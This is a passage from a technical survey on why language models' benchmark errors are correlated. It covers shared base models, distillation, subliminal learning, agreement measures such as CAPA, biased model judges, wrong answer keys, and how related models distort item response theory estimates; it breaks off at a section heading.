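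The size of the term depends on how much a training run's outcome varies by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) retrained small language models on the same data with new random seeds and compared their answers to multiple-choice science questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Late in training, κ settled at about 0.5. Models with the same data and recipe can therefore give quite different answers, so there is a lot of chance variation for fine-tunes to inherit from their base model.

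However, fine-tuned models do not inherit all their errors from the base model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models repeatedly with different seeds and found significant variation in their predictions on individual test items, which total scores can hide.

Bommasani and colleagues' experiments on shared base models gave mixed results. For images, they trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting some from CLIP and others from random weights. Contrary to their expectations, the models that started from random weights failed together the most. They conjecture that these models, trained only on the celebrity photographs, all picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's broader training protected the models built on it. If so, a common base can reduce the dependence that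 comes from sharing a narrow dataset while adding dependence of its own.

The models built on CLIP failed together more when they kept its weights frozen and trained only a final classifier than when they changed all the weights. The same was true of text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights untouched led to about as many joint failures as one that changed them all, so the number of inherited weights was a poor guide to how much models failed together.

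Other evidence is observational. When Gorbett and colleagues read true/false verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models, errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found more shared wrong answers between models from the same company or with the same architecture. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tentatively linked part of the leftover structure in 24 models' errors to two pairs of near-duplicates. Members of a family usually share data and post-training as well as weights, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the base model.

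### Students that copy a teacher

Distillation can be pictured as partial copying. Suppose a teacher errs on a share p of items, all equally hard. A student repeats the teacher's verdict, right or wrong, on a random share c of items, and otherwise errs independently at the same rate p. The student's error rate is cp + (1−c)p = p, so its score gives nothing away. But

P(both wrong) = cp + (1−c)p².

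Subtracting p² from the probability that both models err leaves a covariance of cp(1−p), and dividing by the variance p(1−p) gives a correlation of φ = c. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.6, the teacher and student both err on 13.6% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. When the teacher is wrong, the student is also wrong with probability 0.68.

Students of the same teacher also make errors that are correlated with each other. If each student copies the teacher on its own random 60% of items, two students have a φ of c² = 0.36, and any number of them pooled together is equivalent to at most 2.8 independent models. If they all copy the teacher on the same items, φ is 0.6 and the limit is 1.7.

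Holding the pretraining corpora fixed does not make a student's errors independent of its teacher's, because the teacher's outputs carry its randomness to the student. If the evaluator also holds those outputs fixed and the two models share nothing else, their errors on any given item are independent.

When items also vary in difficulty, the correlation overstates the copying. Let φ₀ be the correlation that the two models would have had without distillation. If copying is unrelated to difficulty, then

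φ = c + (1−c)φ₀.

With φ₀ = 0.25 and c = 0.6, φ is 0.7. Simple agreement is even more misleading. In the example with equally hard items, teacher and student get the same verdict on 87% of items, but two unrelated models with the same error rate would do so on 68%.

So a test of copying needs a comparison with an unrelated student and teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for image classifiers by training more students on a different teacher's outputs. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore arose because both models were good at the task, or because the same images were hard for both.

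Students also matched their teachers less closely than one might expect. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so in principle it could have reproduced the teacher perfectly. The teacher was 70.5% accurate on a task with 100 classes, and the student chose the same class as the teacher on only 77.2% of test images. Stanton and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because the training procedure failed to find the matching weights.

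Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to how often the two agreed. But when the student started from a mixture containing at least 37.5% of the teacher's *final* weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training images. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's final weights, so this is some reason to expect a common base to make models agree more than distillation between separately trained models does.

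Later work also found that students copy their teachers incompletely. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between teachers and students was always below 100%. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Small students' agreement with a 14-billion-parameter teacher reached 89.1% and 94.5% on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and larger students agreed with the teacher less. These figures are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate would agree on the right answer for about 90% of items.

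Inheriting a model's weights and learning from its outputs leave different traces. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares models' weights. Three known derivatives of the language model LLaMA-2-7B score between 0.34 and 1.00, while seven separately trained models with the same architecture score less than 0.00005 in absolute value. The paper's benchmark on small networks counts distilled models as unrelated to their teachers because they share no weights. An evaluator who checks only weights would miss such a relationship, but distillation is visible in outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words and word fragments (tokens) that models rank as most likely. By this measure, distillation moved a student built on a Llama model 0.10 closer to a teacher with which it shared no weights.

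### Influence through unrelated text

A student can take on properties of its teacher that are never mentioned in its training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the experimenters instruct a teacher to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student on them. The student names owls as its favorite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

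Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the student and teacher start with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, then also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In their experiments, the preference did not pass between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Skills can pass in this way too, which matters more for benchmark scores. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, removing anything to do with counting or spelling. Training a student with the same base on these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. Restricting training to one type of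 layer in both teacher and student raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the teacher and student fail on the same items.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the parts of a common origin separately to find out which ones matter. Students learned from number sequences written by teachers that preferred some animal, and control students learned from the numbers of unmodified models. The table gives the share of students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

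| Models | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
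| OLMo | Corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

All these shares are well above chance, so none of the shared properties is necessary. But transfer is far stronger when teacher and student are copies of one trained model than when they share only starting weights or only a training corpus. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between model families. After training on one million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Within one family, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal carried over between two variants of OLMo 3, though less strongly in number sequences than in ordinary text.

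Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions at test time differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary, but the effect may still be unreliable in practice.

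Even an unreliable effect is a problem for an evaluator who tries to condition on training data. The evaluator could account for the teacher's influence by conditioning on the exact number sequences, but not by conditioning on a description of what the data are about. These experiments measured preferences and skills, and did not test whether subliminal learning adds much to error correlations on ordinary benchmarks.

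### Common post-training data and practice

Developers may buy post-training examples from the same suppliers, use the same public instruction sets, or reward similar habits, such as always giving an answer. If two models learn from the same faulty examples, their errors can be dependent even if their pretraining corpora are entirely separate. Holding the post-training data fixed as well restores independence if the developers otherwise work separately. If one model wrote the examples for both developers or rated both models' answers, this is distillation, and that model's random outcome must also be held fixed.

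None of the work described here isolates the effect of training on human ratings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that this training may have pushed its three forecasters towards similar patterns of confidence, but it lists overlapping corpora and similar architectures as other possible causes, and its data can't separate the three.

Related models tend to produce similar outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) matched each of 163 models to the model with the most similar distribution of single-token answers, and found the right family for 59.5%, against 18.4% expected by chance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together, which reflects similarities in how the answers are put together. Pairs with less similar answers by this measure chose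 the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. They note that their measure can pick up the effects of weights, post-training, prompts or sampling settings, so it may help to predict shared errors without revealing which of these caused them.

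## How strongly are current models' errors correlated, and what explains it?

In recent measurements, the average error correlation φ between language models is roughly 0.25 to 0.53, depending on the models and the task. Errors correlate almost as strongly between models from different companies as between models from the same company. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong option far more often than they would by guessing at random. These figures don't show how much of the overlap comes from shared training, because hard questions, tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key also raise them.

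### What the measures count

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. The comparisons of students and teachers showed that raw agreement is high for any two accurate models, even if they have nothing in common.

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction called error consistency. It compares c_obs, the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, with c_exp, the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies a₁ and a₂:

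error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If the two accuracies are equal, error consistency is the same number as φ. Neither measure depends on which wrong answers the models give.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on items that both get wrong. This rate doesn't reflect how often the models err together, so two models with very few shared errors can still have a rate of 100%.

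Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (o − e) / (1 − e), where e = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)·r.

The observed agreement o is the average over items of a score, which is the sum, over the item's options, of the product of the probabilities that the two models assign to each option. In the chance term e, q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option, and r is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). If only the models' chosen answers are known, each chosen answer gets probability 1.

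Suppose models A and B from the earlier example answer 100 four-option questions. Each gets 20 wrong, including 8 that both get wrong, and both are right on 68. The agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 8 shared errors, the observed agreement, o, is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.31. If they choose different wrong options on all 8, o is 0.68 and CAPA is 0.08.

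| Measure | Independent errors | A and B, never the same wrong option | A and B, always the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on answers | 65% | 68% | 76% |
| Error consistency (here equal to φ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

None of these measures corrects for item difficulty. For example, A and B err independently on any given item, yet their error consistency is 0.25. CAPA's chance term is also calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option raises the score. Two identical copies of a model score below 1 on CAPA if the model is unsure of its answers, so models' scores could rise just because the models became more confident. Goel and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other measures and found consistent trends.

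### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Their Hugging Face data covered 349 open-weight models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Their data from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford University, covered 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average in the Hugging Face data and 60% in the HELM data. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7% and 33.3%, respectively. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed more often than chance.

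A regression related each pair's agreement rate to features of the two models. Sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more on HELM. Sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 points more on Hugging Face, but HELM did not consistently report architectures. Together, the features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Because each model appears in many pairs, the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs carry much less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

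Accuracy also predicts agreement. Compared with two HELM models of average accuracy, the regression predicts about 14 points more agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, and about 8 points less for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face, the corresponding differences are an increase of 5 points and a decrease of less than half a point.

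The Hugging Face result also depends on how agreement is measured. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression using the share of matching answers among items that at least one of the two models got wrong. For Hugging Face, this regression predicts about 2 points more agreement when both models are well above average in accuracy, and the same increase when both are well below it. Agreement in this dataset is therefore associated with similar accuracy rather than high accuracy under this measure. In the HELM data, accurate models still agree more.

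One HELM pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, stood out. Both models missed about 22% of the questions, roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. For comparison, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model, matched on 97% of their shared errors. Such close agreement points to some common origin, but that origin can't be identified from the answers.

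#### What this does to a model used as the answer key

Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges in place of an answer key, so that an answer counted as right if it matched the judge's own. A judge of this sort makes two kinds of mistake. It accepts a wrong answer when both models make the same error, and it rejects a right answer when the judge itself is wrong. The other model's score is therefore off by

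P(both choose the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the judge is wrong).

Suppose the judge errs on 20% of items and grades a weaker model, which errs on 40%, by whether their answers match. Both err on 15% of items and give the same wrong answer on 9%. The judge wrongly credits the weaker model on that 9% and wrongly marks it down on the 5% where only the judge errs, so the weaker model scores 64% instead of its true 60%. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, it would score about 9 points below its true accuracy. If the weaker model grades the stronger one instead, they still agree on 64% of items, so the stronger model scores 64% instead of its true 80%.

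In the leaderboard data, judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues found a related bias in which judge models favored written answers from models similar to themselves. Nine judges decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, without seeing a reference answer. On average, a judge's scores had a 0.84 correlation with its similarity to the models it graded, as measured by CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Much of this reflects accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a larger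 Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

#### Similarity and capability

To study capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Because the compared models have similar accuracies, this is better evidence of a link between capability and correlated errors than Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face regression. The two studies used the same leaderboard, though, so their results are not fully independent.

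### Measurements from 2026

Both leaderboard studies are from 2025, so they leave out newer models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured φ for pools that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside smaller and cheaper models.

| Task | Models | Items | Mean φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four easier benchmarks | 15 | 480 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder multiple-choice questions | 15 | 200 | 0.38 |
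| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 0.53 |
| Programming contest problems | 18 | 63 | 0.27 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0.25 |

Differences between these rows are hard to interpret. The pools contain different models, and the GPQA row omits the newest reasoning models because Chen's budget ran out before those models had answered enough questions. The mix of benchmarks also combines tasks of different difficulty, which raises φ by itself.

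Differences in accuracy limit φ too. If one model errs on 10% of items and another on 40%, φ can't exceed 0.41, even if the weaker model repeats every one of the stronger model's errors. To get round this limit, Chen also calculated the tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that a model answers correctly when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between two models' hidden scores. On MATH-500, the tetrachoric correlation averaged 0.78, compared with a φ of 0.53 for the same answers.

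Question format also matters, because a lucky guess can keep models from all failing the same question. Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, the models never all failed the same question. Without them, they all failed the same 10, as graded by a panel of five language models.

In these data, errors are only modestly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. On the mix of benchmarks, φ averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no distinguishable difference between families in their estimation task. Two models' average errors on an item correlated at 0.83 in that task, or about 0.65 when they limited the influence of extreme items.

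Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation among false claims only, which holds the true label fixed. After they adjusted the models' cut-offs to remove a general tendency to answer "yes", the correlation (φ) between the models' text outputs averaged 0.25. That tendency can't explain the remaining correlation, but differences in how hard the claims are to reject still could.

#### A small test of shared confident errors

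*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Each model answered every question many times, and Ding used its most frequent answer. Ding calculated the chance level by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, to account for models that favor certain answer letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
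|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The models usually repeated these shared wrong answers across most of their samples, so the errors were not occasional slips. But the test is small, and all three comparisons reuse GPT-4.1's errors, so their evidence partly overlaps. All four models missed the same six questions. On one, they all answered D although the answer key lists B, and Ding warns that some items may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

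#### Correlated forecasts

The errors of the three forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* were much more strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82. Leakage doesn't seem to be the cause. The average correlation was 0.77 across all 568 questions and 0.78 across the 414 that remained after excluding those that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The study concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

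That conclusion is too strong. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so two models' errors on the same question are correlated simply because they share the outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions resolve as "yes". The outcome has variance 0.25 and each forecast has variance 0.04, so the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than any correlation in the study.

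Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and "no" would be a fairer test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives some better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. It also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these are a useful comparison only if they come from similar yes/no questions.

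### Why accurate models' errors look more alike

Accurate models may share errors because their developers use more of the same data or have converged on similar training methods. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that an alternative architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse. These results hint that data or post-training matters more than architecture, but Goel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They also excluded pairs from the same developer, so copying within a company can't explain the link, but distillation from another company's model could. Neither their analysis nor Kim and colleagues' regression includes the training data, which developers of proprietary models rarely disclose. The controlled experiments described earlier show that shared data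 can make small classifiers fail together, but they did not test whether the effect grows with accuracy.

#### Tempting wrong options

Models can make more similar mistakes as they improve, even without shared training. When a weak model has no relevant information about a question, it guesses, so its wrong answers are spread across all the options. A stronger model rules out the absurd options and, if it still errs, picks the most plausible wrong one. Two such models will choose the same wrong answer even if they were trained on entirely separate texts.

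There is some evidence that models' errors concentrate in this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option. An option may be tempting because many web pages repeat the misconception, so these two causes can overlap.

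A preference for certain answer letters can also produce matching errors. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it still chose D only about 15% of the time, instead of 25%. But letter preference probably doesn't explain the trend with accuracy. When Ali rotated the options for 24 models, letter preference was the largest pattern in their errors beyond overall skill, but this pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

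#### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on a question, the models that answer correctly are all marked wrong for giving the same answer. Such questions account for a larger share of apparent errors in better models.

For example, suppose 5% of a set of four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models make genuine errors independently, choosing wrong options at random. The table shows what an evaluator who trusts the key would find.

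| Genuine error rate of each model | Apparent error rate | φ | Same wrong answer when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 0.08 | 43% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.47 | 91% |

Both measures rise steeply with accuracy even though the models share no genuine errors. A fixed number of questions with incorrect answer keys can therefore produce the same trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues observed.

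Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. Their version of IRT adds two parameters to each item, a floor c and a ceiling d on the chance of matching the key:

P(model i matches the key on item j) = cⱼ + (dⱼ − cⱼ)·σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)).

For a normal item, d is close to 1, because a sufficiently able model will almost always match the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compared how well each version fit the answers. If the d = 0 version fits better, more able models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

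They ranked items by the difference in fit. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled. They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could fit, and 81% of these were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the remaining items. In one flagged item, the labelled best answer is a text claiming that women in Japan are expected to lead business meetings. On items like this, the best models appear to share an error because they are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

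GPT-5.4, a language model, supplied the verdicts behind these percentages after weighing strong models' arguments for and against each key. A misconception shared by strong models could therefore affect both the flag and the verdict. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel point out that this doesn't rule out biases common to the whole set.

The problem also varies greatly between benchmarks. Land and Bikel flagged fewer than 1% of the items in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 32% of those in one set of paired chat answers. They also found that later benchmarks contain faulty keys carried over from MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks where Goel and colleagues saw the rise in similarity.

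Wrong answer keys are a particular concern when every model fails an item. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every model except the specialized reward models disagreed with the key, and treated these items as possible mislabels. All 67 of Chen's models missed the same 17 of the 330 MATH-500 problems. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. Unusually hard items, a shared misconception or wrong labels could each produce these counts.

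Wrong answer keys can't account for all of the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their items as possible key errors, and removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, φ between text outputs was 0.28 on a curated set of statements with almost no labelling errors. That is slightly higher than the 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the dataset with the most labelling errors.

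#### What the answers alone can't separate

A wrong answer key and a tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern in models' answers. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 GPQA questions, which specialists had written and checked. Land and Bikel treated the keys to these six as correct and suggested that weaker models had guessed while stronger ones had converged on a plausible wrong option. An expert could tell the two cases apart by checking the key without seeing the models' answers.

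Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator can't tell from the answers whether two models missed an item because it is hard for any model, because their training corpora lack the same fact, or because similar post-training led them to the same mistake. Neither the regressions on company and architecture nor the comparisons of model families described earlier separate these causes. Goel and colleagues make a similar point about their judges. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and how to do that is still an open problem.

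## How do related models distort latent-trait estimates?

If many of the models in a correctness matrix come from one family, the item parameters estimated with item response theory (IRT) partly describe that family instead of models in general, and their standard errors are too small. The ranking of models is more robust, and in the simplest version of IRT it doesn't change at all if every model answers every item.

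### Two assumptions in one product

Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if model i answers item j correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of a right answer under the IRT model. The product that the analyst maximizes, called the likelihood, is then

L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Pᵢⱼ^(xᵢⱼ) · (1 − Pᵢⱼ)^(1 − xᵢⱼ).

Multiplying probabilities across items assumes local independence among one model's answers, and multiplying across models assumes the same kind of independence among different models' answers to one item. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fit a two-parameter model to a full matrix of answers, which requires both assumptions, but they name only local independence.

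Sibling models and models that saw the same leaked test items directly violate the assumption about models. They also make the assumption about items appear to fail, even if the items have nothing in common except those models' answers to them. Suppose 20 models have the same ability, and a model of that ability has a 50% chance of passing each of two items. Ten of the models are unrelated, and on average a quarter of them fail both items, as independence predicts. The other ten are copies of one model that fails both. Across all 20 models, 75% fail each item and 62.5% fail both, compared with 56.25% under independence, so the two items correlate at 0.33. If the copied model had failed one item and passed the other, the correlation would be −0.33.

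This sort of dependence is hard to find without a mixture of models. Ali had single models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times and checked whether the answers to some questions tended to be right or wrong on the same passes. Ali found no such pattern in any of the 12 runs where each answer had its own random seed, although the test could have missed patterns among small groups of questions. Patterns did appear in the three runs where all questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

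### Twenty rows worth fewer than four models

Each row of the matrix counts as a new respondent, so copies of a model make the item parameters look more precise than they are. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated between 25 and 1,000 independent respondents and found that the error in item parameters shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of respondents. They note that related language models can violate the independence assumption, and that querying one model repeatedly may reduce noise in its row but doesn't add an independent respondent.

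A pool might contain 10 independent models and one further model entered 10 times, all with the same ability. Of the 190 pairs of rows, 45 have correlation 1 and the others have correlation 0, so the average correlation is 0.237. By the earlier formula, the effective number of models is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.237), or about 3.6.

The table shows what happens to an item that half of all models of this ability would get right. The reported standard error is what an analyst would calculate by treating every row as independent.

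| Times the extra model is entered | Rows | Effective number of models | Reported standard error of the success rate | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 20 | 3.6 | 11 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 110 | 1.2 | 5 points | 45 points |

The copies make the estimates worse, because equal weighting counts one model's luck on an item ten times. The analyst would get better estimates from 11 rows, one per distinct model, than from all 20.

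Real siblings are not exact copies. If the 10 related models have a correlation r with each other once ability and item parameters are fixed, the effective number of models is 20/(1 + 4.5r). At r = 0.4 this is 7.1. Above r = 0.18 it is less than 11, and the analyst would estimate the success rate more precisely by keeping one sibling and discarding the other nine. Using φ in place of r would overstate the loss, because r excludes the correlation explained by ability and difficulty.

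### Which way the item parameters move

Copies also pull difficulty estimates towards the family's own results. If the shared ability in the example is θ = 0, an item that half of such models get right has difficulty b = 0. If the copied model fails the item, only 5 of the 20 rows are right on average, and the estimate rises to b = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the copied model passes it, the estimate falls to about −1.1. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that any IRT estimate depends on who took the test, and here one model makes up half of the test-takers.

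The effect of adding copies of a model on an item's estimated discrimination depends on that model's ability. Suppose five independent models have ability −1, five have ability +1, and an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. We then add ten copies of a model with ability +1. The table treats the abilities as known and uses the average results of the independent models.

| Rows | Success at θ = −1 | Success at θ = +1 | Estimated discrimination |
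|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models only | 27% | 73% | 1.00 |
| With ten copies that pass the item | 27% | 91% | 1.66 |
| With ten copies that fail the item | 27% | 24% | −0.07 |

Analysts usually require discrimination to be positive, so an item whose estimate would otherwise be negative would get a value close to zero. Items that a strong family of models passes therefore look highly informative, and items that it fails look nearly useless. For a weak family, the pattern reverses. In both cases, the scale shifts towards whatever separates that family from the other models.

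Discrimination estimates are unstable even without this problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 192 language models on safety benchmarks, counting a safe or truthful response as a right answer. They split the language models randomly in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

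The improvement doesn't show that the parameters would hold for unrelated models. Of the 192 models, 36 were Qwen models. A random split puts members of a family that large in both halves, and their shared response patterns make the two sets of estimates agree.

### When rankings survive

In the one-parameter version of IRT, known as the Rasch model, every item has the same discrimination. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θᵢ to zero gives

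Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = Σⱼ σ(θᵢ − bⱼ).

The left side is the model's raw score. The right side rises with θᵢ and is the same function for every model that answered the same items. A model with a higher raw score therefore gets a higher ability estimate, whatever the item difficulties are. Copies can stretch or compress the gaps between ability estimates, but they can't change the order.

This protection disappears when models answer different items. Suppose two models each get half of their items right, but one answered only items that the copied model failed and the other answered only items that the copied model passed. With the distorted difficulties from the example, their estimated abilities are +1.1 and −1.1, although the two sets of items are equally hard for models in general. Handling missing answers is one of IRT's main attractions, and *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues for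 IRT over simple averages when answers are missing. However, its controlled simulations generate answers from a two-parameter model, in which respondents are independent.

In the two-parameter model, the corresponding equation is

Σⱼ aⱼxᵢⱼ = Σⱼ aⱼσ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)).

When items differ in discrimination, a model's estimated ability depends on a score that weights each item by its discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on competing definitions of capability, notes that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates if they err on different items. Adding near-copies of a model changes these weights, which can change the ranking of models outside that model's family.

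For example, suppose 20 items have equal true discrimination and a strong, heavily copied model passes 12 of them. Model C passes 8 of those 12 and 3 of the other 8, for a raw score of 11. Model D passes 6 of the 12 and 6 of the 8, for a raw score of 12. With equal weights, D ranks higher. With weights of 1.66 on the first 12 items and almost zero on the rest, C scores 13.3 and D scores 10.0. C overtakes D because its right answers overlap more with those of the copied model.

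The Rasch model may not be a safer choice, because its assumption of equal discriminations rarely fits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it on all eight benchmarks they tested, and their estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. However, their likelihood-ratio tests also treat models as independent respondents. In the example above, copies alone produced discrimination estimates of 1.66 and nearly zero for items with identical true discriminations. Related models can therefore cause such a test to reject the Rasch model even when it is correct.

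#### A family visible in the estimates

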